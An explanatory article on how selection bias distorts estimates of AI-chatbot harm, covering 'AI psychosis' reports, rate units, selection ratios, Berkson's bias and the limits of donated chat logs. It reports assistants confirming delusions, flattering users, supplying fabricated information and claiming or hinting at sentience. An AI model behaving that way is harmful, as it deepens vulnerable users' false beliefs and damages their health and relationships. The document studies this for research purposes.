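# Selection bias in estimates of how often AI assistants harm people in conversation

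## What is being counted, and out of how many

Selection bias is an error in an estimate that arises when the way people get into a sample makes them different from the people outside it. It matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most of what the public knows about harm from conversations with them comes from people who had a reason to come forward.

Many of their accounts are grave. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of a man who opened ChatGPT to help with his son's assignment and within three weeks was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He became paranoid and sleepless, and he had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Other accounts end in job loss, violence or death. These harms plainly happen, but how often is much less clear. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million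 users a week (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*), so a few hundred known bad outcomes could be nearly all that occurred or a tiny fraction.

### Three meanings of "harm"

Writers use "harm" to mean different things. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 articles and found that the word covered suicidal thoughts and dependence in users, as well as false statements and poor crisis responses by the chatbot.

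Harmful behaviour is a reply that is bad in itself, such as one that endorses a delusion, whether or not it hurts anyone. A sign of distress is anything in a user's messages that suggests a mental health problem, whatever its cause and however the assistant answers. Conversational harm is damage to a person's beliefs, health, relationships or safety to which a conversation with an AI assistant contributed. Each can occur without the other two. A man may show signs of distress because he is already certain that the police have bugged his flat, and get a careful answer that does him no damage. An assistant may behave harmfully by flattering a user absurdly, and the user may laugh it off. Someone may be harmed by giving up a career after months of encouragement, though a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single reply.

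Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured something close to all three in the same 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In 0.076% of conversations, the assistant confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information at a level they rated severe. About one conversation in 300 had markers of severe vulnerability in the user. In 0.048%, they found evidence that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as the user acting on it. The largest of these numbers is about seven times the smallest, and a careless writer could report any of them as "the rate of harm". The 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076%, because the researchers looked for adopted beliefs in conversations they rated moderate as well as severe. They consider the 0.048% probably a lower bound, because the chat doesn't show when a user acts on a false belief and never mentions it again.

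In the definition of conversational harm, the word "contributed" is hard to apply because it means that without the conversation the damage would not have happened, or would have been milder or later, and nobody can observe that directly. In *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous gave the Harvard Gazette the example of a person in the early stages of schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The illness would probably have developed without the chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that symptoms may also lead to heavy chatbot use. According to *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a review of possible mechanisms, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. A single case can rarely establish this. Better evidence would come from comparing the rates at which delusions arise in people with different exposure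 to chatbots.

### "AI psychosis" as a label

In 2025, the press made "AI psychosis" the usual name for these cases. The term is descriptive, not a diagnosis, and researchers who use it generally say so. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses it only as a heuristic label.

The term "AI psychosis" is also imprecise. Delusions, hallucinations, disorganised behaviour and disorganised speech are each psychotic symptoms, as the National Academy of Medicine explains in *What is AI Psychosis?*, but the reported chatbot cases consist overwhelmingly of delusions. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer "AI delusions" in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

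Anyone who counts cases has to decide what the label covers. Torous and two co-authors distinguish four roles an assistant can play: catalyst (it sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis), amplifier (it worsens existing symptoms), co-author (it helps build a story that leads to risky acts) and object (the delusion is about the AI). A count of catalysts will be far smaller than a count of all four. Torous thinks catalysts are very rare, and complains that people now apply the label to any psychosis that involves AI.

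Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, consider whether psychiatry should recognise a distinct condition linked to AI use. They argue that recognition would help clinicians miss fewer cases and let researchers agree on what counts as a case, without which no two prevalence studies measure quite the same thing. Their arguments against it are the risk of building a syndrome out of anecdotes, the causal claim implied by the name, stigma, and the possibility that existing diagnoses already allow for AI use as a trigger. Recognition would also affect the count, because more doctors would ask about chatbots and recorded cases would rise even if nothing else had changed.

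### Numerators and denominators

A rate has a numerator, the number of cases found, and a denominator, the number of people, conversations or messages checked for them. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter, compares 1,000 cases of flu in Ashland, New Hampshire, with 100,000 in New York City. Ashland has about 2,000 residents, so half the town is ill, compared with little more than 1% of New York City.

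Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time or within a stated window. Everyone in the numerator must also belong to the denominator. Incidence is the number of new cases per person per unit of time. For a rare condition whose rate is steady, the two are linked by a simple approximation:

prevalence ≈ incidence × average duration

Suppose that 12 in every 10,000 users develop a delusion each year and that each delusion lasts four months, the median length of symptoms in the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed. About 4 in 10,000 users would then be affected at any moment. If each delusion lasted a year, the figure would be 12 in 10,000, even though the same number of people fell ill. A rise in prevalence may therefore mean that assistants are starting more delusions or prolonging the same number.

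A rate also needs a target population, meaning the people or conversations the claim is about. A rate measured among psychiatric patients in one city may not hold for weekly users of one assistant or for all adults in a country.

### The same year, counted four ways

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, who all use it every week for a year. Of these, 980 are light users, who have one conversation a week and send ten messages in it. The other 20 are heavy users, who have ten conversations a week and send 50 messages in each. They are 2% of the users but send just over half of the messages.

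Over the year, 20 people voice a delusion to the assistant. Sixteen are light users, who each do so in two messages of a single conversation. Four are heavy users, who each go through a ten-week episode and have two conversations a week that contain five delusional messages each.

| Unit | Number with a delusion | Total | Rate | Heavy users' share of the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 432 | 1,029,600 | 0.042% | 93% |
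| Conversation | 96 | 61,360 | 0.16% | 83% |
| User-week | 56 | 52,000 | 0.11% | 71% |
| User over the year | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 20% |

All four rates are correct, and the highest is nearly fifty times the lowest. A company could announce that one message in 2,400 contains a delusion, and a critic could reply that one user in 50 has voiced one.

The unit sampled also determines whose problems a researcher sees. Nine out of ten delusional messages drawn at random will involve the same four people, whereas most affected users drawn at random will have had only one strange conversation.

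Converting one rate into another requires further information, such as how often the same people reappear. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 gives 5.6% a year, almost three times the true value, because it counts heavy users again each week they appear. If the same one or two people had accounted for the weekly cases all year, the annual figure would have been close to 0.1%. Every row counts signs of distress, so the table doesn't show how many of the 20 people the assistant harmed, or whether it harmed others who never voiced a delusion.

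Mistakes about units are common. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, and it also gave separate figures for users and messages for suicidal thoughts. In *ChatGPT*, the German news site heise reported the user figure for suicidal thoughts as a share of weekly conversations, which gave 1.2 million conversations, whereas OpenAI's estimate implies 1.2 million people.

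Specialists also compare percentages that have different denominators. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, classified 0.013% of a hospital system's mental health patients as cases and wrote that this "converges" with OpenAI's percentages. But their figure covers patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's cover one week's users and a pool of messages, so the similar digits are not evidence that the findings agree.

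A survey by the American Psychological Association, which Scientific American covered in *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, is easy to misread in a similar way. In the survey, 77% of psychologists said their patients use AI. If every psychologist had 30 patients and only one patient in 20 used AI, about 79% of psychologists would still have at least one patient who did.

### How cases come to light

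Ascertainment is the process by which a case is noticed, recorded and counted. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, connect it with the chatbot and report it to someone who keeps records, and the record then has to meet a researcher's definition of a case. Cases drop out at each step, some kinds more often than others.

Morrin and colleagues studied 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through a web form. Of these, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Loss of insight, meaning that the person could not recognise the belief as a symptom, was 38 percentage points more common in the second-hand accounts. This is roughly what one would expect if deluded people do not report themselves as deluded, though the researchers acknowledge that relatives may write in about worse cases.

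The form affected some of the results. It did not ask relatives about earlier diagnoses, and only 9% of their reports mention a psychiatric one, compared with 55% of first-hand reports. Even when reading the same text, paired raters initially agreed in only 71% of reports about whether delusions were present.

Most known cases reach researchers by one of three routes. Some people donate their chat logs. Moore and colleagues, for example, obtained 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, or about 20,000 messages each. Others go public by posting screenshots, talking to journalists or suing, and others reach a clinician. All three routes produce self-selected samples, because the people in them, or someone acting for them, chose to come forward. How misleading such a sample is depends on the selection ratio, which is the chance that a harmed person enters it divided by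 the chance that an unharmed person does. The alternative is to pick conversations, users or members of the public at random and only then look for cases. Each conversation or person then has a known chance of inclusion, and the denominator is known too.

Without a denominator, even experienced observers get opposite impressions. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he had admitted a dozen people that year with psychosis after they spent excessive time with AI. Torous, in Boston, read the news and expected a wave of such patients but did not see one. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville did notice a rise and used patient records to measure it. All of them may be describing their own clinics accurately.

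### Why the rate matters

If all 185 reports are true and each concerns a different person, the total number of people harmed depends on what share of them filled in the form. If one in ten did, about 1,850 people were harmed, or about two in a million of the 900 million users. If only one in 100,000 did, 18.5 million people were harmed, or about two in a hundred. Researchers would have the same 185 reports of delusions and broken marriages in either case.

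The two rates call for different responses. At two in a million, clinicians could do much of the useful work by asking new psychiatric patients about their chatbot use, as Au Yeung and colleagues recommend, and by helping the families who come forward. Automatic detection would have the problem OpenAI describes in tests for rare diseases, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the rate were two in a hundred, clinics could not handle all the cases, and the first thing to change would be how the assistant talks to everyone.

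## How self-selection changes an estimate

Suppose a million people use an assistant and it has contributed to harm in 1,000 of them, a prevalence of 0.1%. Researchers ask users to donate their chat logs. One in ten harmed users agrees, compared with one in 1,000 of the others, who have less reason to take part. The researchers receive logs from 100 harmed people and 999 unharmed ones, so harmed people make up 9.1% of the donors. That is 91 times the prevalence among all users, even though every donor told the truth and the researchers made no arithmetic errors.

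### The selection ratio

The same calculation works for any numbers. Let p be the true prevalence, R the selection ratio and s the chance that an unharmed person enters the sample. A harmed person then enters with chance Rs. Out of N people, about NpRs harmed and N(1 − p)s unharmed ones end up in the sample. Dividing the harmed by the total removes N and s, which leaves:

share of the sample that is harmed = pR / (pR + 1 − p)

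In the example, R is 100. If only one in 10,000 unharmed users had donated, R would be 1,000 and harmed people would make up 50% of the donors, even though the true rate would still be 0.1%.

Collecting more logs does not reduce the bias, because N and s drop out. A campaign that brought in ten times as many people of both kinds would still give an estimate of 9.1%.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of harmed people divided by the number of unharmed people. The odds in the sample are R times the odds in the population. A sample in which half the people are harmed could therefore come from any of these populations:

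| True prevalence | Selection ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |

The sample alone can't show which row applies. To measure R directly, a researcher would need to know how many harmed people stayed out of the sample, and a researcher who knew that would already know the prevalence.

R can also change while the rate of harm stays the same. Suppose a newspaper runs a series on AI delusions and harmed readers become twice as likely to donate their logs. R rises from 100 to 200, and the harmed share of the sample rises from 9.1% to 16.7%, which would look like a surge in harm.

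R also differs between kinds of harm, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. For example, delusions and emotional dependence might each affect one user in 1,000. People who have come out of a delusion might be 100 times as likely as unharmed users to come forward, but dependent users only ten times as likely, because few of them think anything is wrong. The sample would then contain ten cases of delusion for every case of dependence, and a reader might conclude that dependence is a minor problem.

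### Why a million volunteers can be worth fifty people

Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much a large sample is worth when nobody controls who enters it. Give every user two numbers: inclusion, which is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and outcome, which is 1 for harmed people and 0 for the unharmed. The prevalence in the sample equals the average of inclusion × outcome over the whole population, divided by f, the fraction of the population sampled. Subtracting the true prevalence leaves the covariance of inclusion and outcome, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of inclusion is √(f(1 − f)). So:

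error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between inclusion and outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Across random samples ρ averages zero, and if the population is large, it is very small in any one sample. When people select themselves, ρ need not be small. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for every sample in which the outcomes are recorded correctly.

Take an assistant with 800 million users, of whom one million donate their logs. The true prevalence is again 0.1%, and harmed users are about 5.5 times as likely as the average user to donate. About 5,500 of the million donors are therefore harmed, and the estimate is 0.55% instead of 0.1%, an error of 0.45 percentage points. The fraction sampled is 1/800, so the middle term is √799, or about 28.3. The standard deviation is √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 0.0316. Dividing the error by both gives:

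ρ = 0.0045 / (28.3 × 0.0316) ≈ 0.005

In most research a correlation of 0.005 would count as nothing. Meng's formula for the effective sample size, meaning the size of a random sample with the same typical error, gives a different impression:

effective size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² ≈ 49

The million logs give an estimate with about the same typical error (the root of the average squared error) as a random sample of 50 users. That measure doesn't show how poor a sample of 50 is for estimating the rate of a rare harm. About 95% of such samples would contain no harmed user and give a rate of zero, and nearly all the others would contain one and give a rate of 2%. A random sample of 10,000 users, a hundredth of the number who donated, would have a typical error of about 0.03 percentage points.

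Worse, the estimate from the donated logs would look precise. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.535% to 0.565%, far from the true rate. With ten million donors who selected themselves in the same way, the estimate would still be 0.55%, and the interval would be about a third as wide. Meng calls this pattern, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate, the Big Data Paradox.

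The value of 0.005 is realistic for at least one kind of survey. Meng found a correlation of about that size between responding to a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election and supporting Donald Trump, whose voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The chatbot figure is lower because a million people are only 0.125% of 800 million. The problem persisted in 2024. In the poll analysed in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), the error in the estimate of Trump's support exceeded ten standard deviations in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within the normal margin in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming.

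Meng could calculate the correlation ρ only because the votes had been counted. It can't be calculated from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has the same value for inclusion and a correlation needs variation. Harm from chatbots has no official count to check against, so the best available evidence on how wrong an estimate from a large sample can be comes from subjects that do have one.

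### Large surveys of vaccination

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Responses | How it reached people | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Facebook news feed | 17 points |
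| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | text message and email | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 4.2 points |

Both big surveys overstated uptake. In April, the 250,000 weekly answers to the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. The small survey's confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

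Even moderate selection can produce errors this large. If half of all adults have had a dose and those adults are twice as likely as the others to answer, the selection-ratio formula gives 67%, which is 17 points too high. For a harm with a true prevalence of 0.1%, the same ratio gives 0.2%, which is only a tenth of a point too high but double the true value.

The organisers of the Facebook survey also invited a random sample of active users rather than calling for volunteers. The results still depended on who used Facebook and who answered. A company that showed a survey to randomly chosen users inside its own assistant would have the same problem, because some people would close the window without answering.

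Part of the error came from differences in education. In the Household Pulse data, 39% of people with no more than a high school education had received a dose, compared with 67% of those with a postgraduate degree. The less educated group makes up 39% of US adults but made up only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after weighting by age and gender. Household Pulse weighted by education and race, but its estimate still had a large error. Its respondents must have differed from other people of the same race and education in some way that the weighting didn't correct.

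The bias in the two large surveys also distorted trends and differences between states. Their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to double digits in May, so both exaggerated the rise in vaccination. In March, their rankings of the states barely agreed with the official ranking (the rank correlation was 0.31 for the Facebook survey and 0.26 for Household Pulse, where 1 would be perfect agreement). By May, the agreement was much better, at 0.78 and 0.74.

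*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, objects that the correlation is calculated from a survey's total error, so it reflects other faults, such as badly worded questions, as well as selection. It also argues that the correlation does not show whether a survey can track trends. Bradley and colleagues accept that the correlation includes measurement error and can rise even when people's willingness to respond stays the same. The objection about the cause of the error is fair, but the estimates' slopes were wrong whatever the cause. The same objection applies to surveys about chatbots. If a survey asks "Has an AI ever made you believe something strange?", the result will be wrong partly because of who responds and partly because of how they interpret the question.

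Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure. In India, a small, designed survey did better than a larger one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the larger survey, with about 25,000 respondents, overstated vaccine uptake by 37 percentage points on average, while the smaller, with about 2,700, overstated it by 14. A survey with a 14-point error would still be a poor guide to a harm that affects one person in 1,000.

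### Berkson's bias

Besides distorting a single rate, selection can make two unrelated things look related. Epidemiologists call this Berkson's bias, after Berkson's *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) retells his examples, which concern diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder. Either can put a person in hospital, so the two may look related among hospital patients even if they are independent in the population.

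Nguyen and colleagues also give a simpler example. Some guests get a fever after a party, either because they ate bad sandwiches or because they already had flu. Among the feverish guests, anyone who skipped the sandwiches must have had flu. In this group, flu therefore seems linked to skipping the sandwiches, though neither affects the other.

The same thing can happen with donated chat logs. Suppose that among 100,000 users, 1% have had a delusion and 10% are emotionally dependent on the assistant, and that the two are independent. A project asks for logs from anyone who has had a bad experience. Users with only one of these problems have a 10% chance of donating, users with both have a 19% chance, and users with neither have a 0.1% chance.

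| | Users | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion and dependence | 100 | 19 |
| Delusion only | 900 | 90 |
| Dependence only | 9,900 | 990 |
| Neither | 89,100 | 89 |

Among all users, 1% of people who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot have had a delusion, the same rate as among everyone else. Among donors, 1.9% of dependent people have had one, compared with 50% of the others. A researcher who had data only from donors might wrongly conclude that emotional dependence on a chatbot protects people against delusions.

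How large the false connection is depends on how the two causes combine. The usual measure of a connection is the odds ratio, here the odds of a delusion among dependent users divided by the odds among the others, which equals 1 when there is no connection. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, start from a known result:

odds ratio in the sample = true odds ratio × (chance of entry with both × chance with neither) / (chance with the first only × chance with the second only)

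For the donors, the multiplier is 0.19 × 0.001 / (0.1 × 0.1), or 0.019, so a true odds ratio of 1 becomes 0.019. The multiplier can also exceed 1. Suppose a reporter covers 2% of cases in which someone is both deluded and dependent, because those make the best stories, but only 0.2% of cases with either problem alone and 0.1% with neither. The multiplier is then 5, so a true odds ratio of 1 becomes 5, and the reporter's choice of cases alone makes dependence look like a strong risk factor for delusions.

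If entry depends on only one of the two factors, the multiplier is 1 and selection doesn't change the odds ratio. A project could attract far too many people with delusions and still measure the link with dependence correctly, provided that dependence didn't affect who took part, either among people with delusions or among people without them. Jiang and Ding point out that case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, rely on this fact.

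Berkson's bias turns up in real data. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) compares a group of British mothers with a sub-study of about 1,000 of them. Smokers were less likely to be in the sub-study, and women with degrees were more likely to be. A genetic score for smoking had no relation to having a degree in the whole group, but in the sub-study, women with a higher score were more likely to have a degree. In an older case concerning autopsies, a professor had claimed that arteriosclerosis and cancer tend not to occur together. In *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician recalls how he and a physician showed that the different death risks of the two diseases could produce the pattern by themselves.

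Choosing whom to test can introduce the same bias. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* reports that, early in the pandemic, 811 of the 2,556 characteristics examined among volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, were associated with whether a person had been tested for COVID-19. Doctors choose which patients to ask about chatbots, and probably ask more often when a patient is young or talks about technology. That alone could make youth and an interest in technology look related to AI delusions, or to each other.

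### Survivorship

People who have died can't volunteer for a sample. Unless a relative can open the account, their conversations are missing from any collection of donated logs, so the collection will contain too few of the worst outcomes. A sample of lawsuits may contain too many, because a death gives a family a reason to sue.

A user who feels ashamed after an episode may delete their whole chat history, in which case a donation project loses the case. If the user deletes only the most embarrassing conversations and donates the rest, the case stays in the sample but looks milder than it was. A reader of the log may then wonder how such ordinary replies could have led to so much trouble.

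People who still believe a delusion are also missing from the reports, because they don't think they have been harmed. A man convinced that he and his chatbot have discovered a new physics might write to a university about it, but not to a support group. Suppose that 1,000 users develop delusions and 600 of them recover. If 2% of those who recover report what happened and nobody else does, researchers will receive 12 reports, all from people who recovered. From these reports, they would estimate a recovery rate of 100%, when the true rate is 60%.

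Relatives can supply some of the missing reports, but only if they are close enough to notice the harm. Someone who lives alone and talks mostly to an assistant may have nobody to file a report, and that isolation could well be a risk factor for the harm itself.

### Length bias

A researcher, doctor or worried relative has far more chances to notice an episode that lasts a year than one that lasts a week. A sample of episodes under way on a given day therefore overrepresents long ones.

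Suppose that new episodes of delusion begin at a steady rate, and that out of every 100 episodes, 90 last 2 weeks and 10 last 40 weeks. The short episodes add up to 180 weeks of illness and the long ones to 400. On any given day, about 69% of the people affected are in a long episode, although only 10% of episodes are long. The average episode lasts 5.8 weeks, but the episodes under way on that day last an average of 28.2 weeks from start to finish.

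The general rule is:

average length in the sample = true average × (1 + CV²)

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average. If every episode lasted equally long, there would be no bias. When the CV is 1, the sample average is twice the true average, as *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies* notes for a different kind of duration.

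Research on dementia shows how much this can matter. *A Reevaluation of the Duration of Survival After the Onset of Dementia* (Wolfson, Wolfson and colleagues, 2001) used a Canadian study that had screened 10,263 randomly chosen people aged 65 or over. The researchers analysed 821 who already had dementia, established when each person's symptoms had begun, and followed them for five years. The median survival from onset was 6.6 years. But people whose illness progressed quickly had often died before the screening and so could not be included. Adjusting for this halved the estimated median to 3.3 years.

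Length bias does not depend on people volunteering, since it occurred in the Canadian sample, which was random. A company that examined every conversation on its service during one day would also overrepresent long episodes.

Long episodes probably also dominate voluntary reports, since they do more damage and give families more time to look for help. The median of four months in the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed is therefore probably too long for delusions in general. Overestimating the duration makes the estimate of new cases too low. If episodes last two months on average, a prevalence of 4 in 10,000 means 24 new cases a year per 10,000 users, not the 12 calculated earlier for four months.

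### When selection hides harm

Self-selection can also make an estimate too low, because R is below 1 whenever harm makes people less likely to take part. UK Biobank invited about nine million people, and about 5% joined. Munafò and colleagues report that 11% of those who joined were smokers, compared with 19% of the general population. Dividing the odds of smoking in the first group by the odds in the second gives an R of about 0.53, so smokers were roughly half as likely as non-smokers to join. Anyone who treated the volunteers as typical would underestimate how common smoking is, along with the diseases it causes.

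In a long-running study of British families, mothers and children with a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia were less likely to complete questionnaires or attend clinics. If the same holds for surveys about AI, the people most prone to psychosis will be more likely to drop out.

Suppose an assistant shows its users a questionnaire about their wellbeing. Some of those with delusions think the company is spying on them and refuse to answer, others are too unwell to respond, and some have already lost their jobs and stopped paying for the service. If harmed users are a quarter as likely as the rest to answer, the company would report one case in 4,000 users when the true prevalence is one in 1,000.

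The direction of the error can differ between samples on the same subject. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official figures for people aged 18 to 59. The survey estimates ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 too high. Most surveys overstated uptake, but seven of the eight earliest understated it.

Opposite tendencies can also occur in the same sample. If 80% of harmed users don't recognize the harm and never come forward, while the other 20% are 50 times as likely as unharmed users to do so, R for the whole group is 10. The sample then overstates the prevalence of harm but leaves out every harmed user who doesn't recognize it. To tell whether an estimate is too high or too low, one therefore has to know both why some people came forward and why others did not.

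### What a selected sample can still show

Even in a self-selected sample, one well-documented case shows that something can happen, however unusual the person who reported it. If the account of the man with the mathematical formula is accurate, delusions can develop during heavy chatbot use in someone with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis, whether or not the chatbot contributed.

Self-selection also doesn't change the order of events within a case. A chat log shows whether the user or the assistant first suggested that the user had a special mission, and whether the assistant began to agree before or after the user wrote about not sleeping. But self-selection can change the share of logs in which the assistant made the suggestion first, because donors may be more willing to hand over conversations in which the assistant is clearly to blame. A researcher who finds that order in 70% of donated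 logs has learned that it happens, and something about how, but not that it is usual.

Finally, a selected sample gives a minimum count. If the 185 reports to the Human Line Project are true and concern different people, at least 185 people have had such experiences. Compared with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, that is about one in five million. Adding cases from hospitals, courts and newspapers can raise the minimum, as long as each person is counted only once. A count of conversational harm in the strict sense should include only cases where the chatbot probably made a difference, so if reviewers accepted 100 of the 185, the minimum would be 100. Counting harmed people who stayed silent could only raise that number, possibly by a lot.

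## Chat logs donated by people who report harm

A donated chat log contains what the user and the assistant wrote, in order, sometimes over years. Few other records of conversational harm are as detailed. In the main study of such logs, Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. The study's percentages describe what happened inside conversations that had already gone wrong, so they are not rates of harm among chatbot users.

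### How 19 people came to be in the study

The researchers collected the logs through a survey open from September 2025 to January 2026. They recruited participants through the Human Line Project, the support group whose web-form reports Morrin and colleagues analysed, and through journalists who had covered such cases. The website of SPIRALS, the Stanford project behind the study, asks visitors, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?", which gives people who haven't had one little reason to read on. The researchers then dropped any log without signs of delusion.

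A sample recruited this way can't be used to estimate how common harm is. Unharmed users had almost no chance of getting in, so the selection ratio is practically infinite. Harmed people would make up the whole sample whether one user in ten had been harmed or one in ten million. The exclusion rule also guaranteed that all 19 participants would show signs of delusion, even if most people who came forward had suffered some other harm.

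*AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, wrongly describes the material as 19 conversations. The actual number is about 250 times as large.

### The Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson, from Quebec, founded the group in March 2025, after a relative came to believe he had developed a sentient AI and ended up in a psychiatric hospital. Patriquin (2025) reports in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* that Brisson sent questionnaires to people who had posted about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of them reported a hospitalisation or a death. Brisson concluded that the problem was huge, but he had written only to people who had already posted about a bad experience, so six in ten is at best the rate of hospitalisation or death among posters who answer questionnaires.

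The response rate is uncertain. Patriquin writes that Brisson contacted more than 100 people, whereas Michigan Public (2026) quotes him as saying he messaged about 25 in the first week. Ten replies would be a response rate of under 10% by the first count and 40% by the second. Both accounts could be accurate if he sent most of the questionnaires after that week.

By November 2025, the group had documented more than 240 cases. Irish Tech News repeats later totals from The Guardian of 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, in stories from 22 countries. Even if the number of cases had stayed at 240, suicides and hospitalisations would make up at most 44% of them, compared with 60% of the first ten replies. The difference could be due to chance, since ten replies is a small sample, or the share could have fallen because the group had become better known and was hearing about milder cases.

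The same totals include a claim that more than 60% of members had no history of mental illness. If that were true of harmed users in general, most of them would have had no obvious warning sign. However, the group's form did not ask relatives about earlier diagnoses, and few relatives mentioned one. Of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 67% did not mention an earlier diagnosis, although the share was below half among first-hand reports. The group may have counted such reports as "no history", or it may have calculated its figure differently, so it is worth checking the method before quoting the figure.

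The group tries to show the harm AI systems cause so that companies will change how those systems treat people. Its staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for stories of harm and refer people to counsellors, lawyers, journalists and academics. It also vets who may join its support meetings, because defenders of AI had disrupted earlier ones, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. These practices are reasonable for a support group that also campaigns, but researchers who recruit there meet people whom the group has already selected.

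The same person may appear in a support group's files, a lawsuit, a newspaper article and an academic dataset, so adding up their cases could count that person more than once. These sources are closely connected, as they are in the case of Allan Brooks, an Ontario man who had come to believe that he had discovered a dangerous equation. Brisson found him on Reddit. The support group referred Brooks to the lawyers who now represent him against OpenAI, and later hired him. Moore and colleagues thank both men for putting them in touch with participants.

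### Who hands over a chat log

The study had at most eight donors for every 100 cases that the Human Line Project had documented by November 2025. The true figure is probably lower, because some participants came through journalists and the group went on collecting cases. Low participation is common even when researchers ask for less intimate material. UK Biobank, for example, had a participation rate of 5%.

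Potential donors drop out at several stages. Suppose that 1,000 people have had a delusion to which a chatbot contributed. Half of them come to recognize this, a tenth of those hear about the study, a fifth of those agree to take part, and half of those still have their logs and manage to export them. The researchers receive logs from five people. If people who deleted their history out of shame had worse episodes than the rest, their absence would by itself make the collection too mild. The collection could instead be too severe if people with a lawsuit are more willing to take part.

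Some of this selection is visible in the logs themselves. Eleven participants supplied files in the formats that ChatGPT uses for exports. The other eight sent documents or PDFs, and five of those sent a single conversation. A full export includes ordinary conversations about recipes and spreadsheets, but a person who picks one conversation for a study of harm will probably pick a bad one. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so somebody else must have supplied that log.

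Only four participants gave any demographic information. Three were men and one was a woman, all between 30 and 55. So the study can't show whether men or middle-aged people are at greater risk, and researchers can't reweight the sample to correct for age or sex.

Selection also occurs inside each log. ChatGPT lets users ask for a new reply if they dislike the first, and the export keeps both as branches of a tree. The researchers had to choose one branch, normally the one on which the conversation ended. If a user rejected a sceptical reply and continued from an enthusiastic one, that branch would make the chatbot seem to have agreed straight away, but nobody knows how often this happened.

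Interviews with people from the same communities can add detail, but they cannot correct for this selection. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from an online community for those who have had such interactions. If their accounts match the logs, that may be partly because the same sort of person volunteers for both.

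### What the percentages are percentages of

Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing a delusion, declaring romantic interest or discouraging self-harm. A language model read each message along with the three before it and scored how strongly each code applied, from 0 to 10. Scores above a cutoff counted as a match.

In this way the researchers found delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of chatbot messages. They also report signs of delusion in more than 45% of all messages. This figure is higher because it covers a group of codes, including talk of awakening and consciousness, and chatbots' false claims about what they can do.

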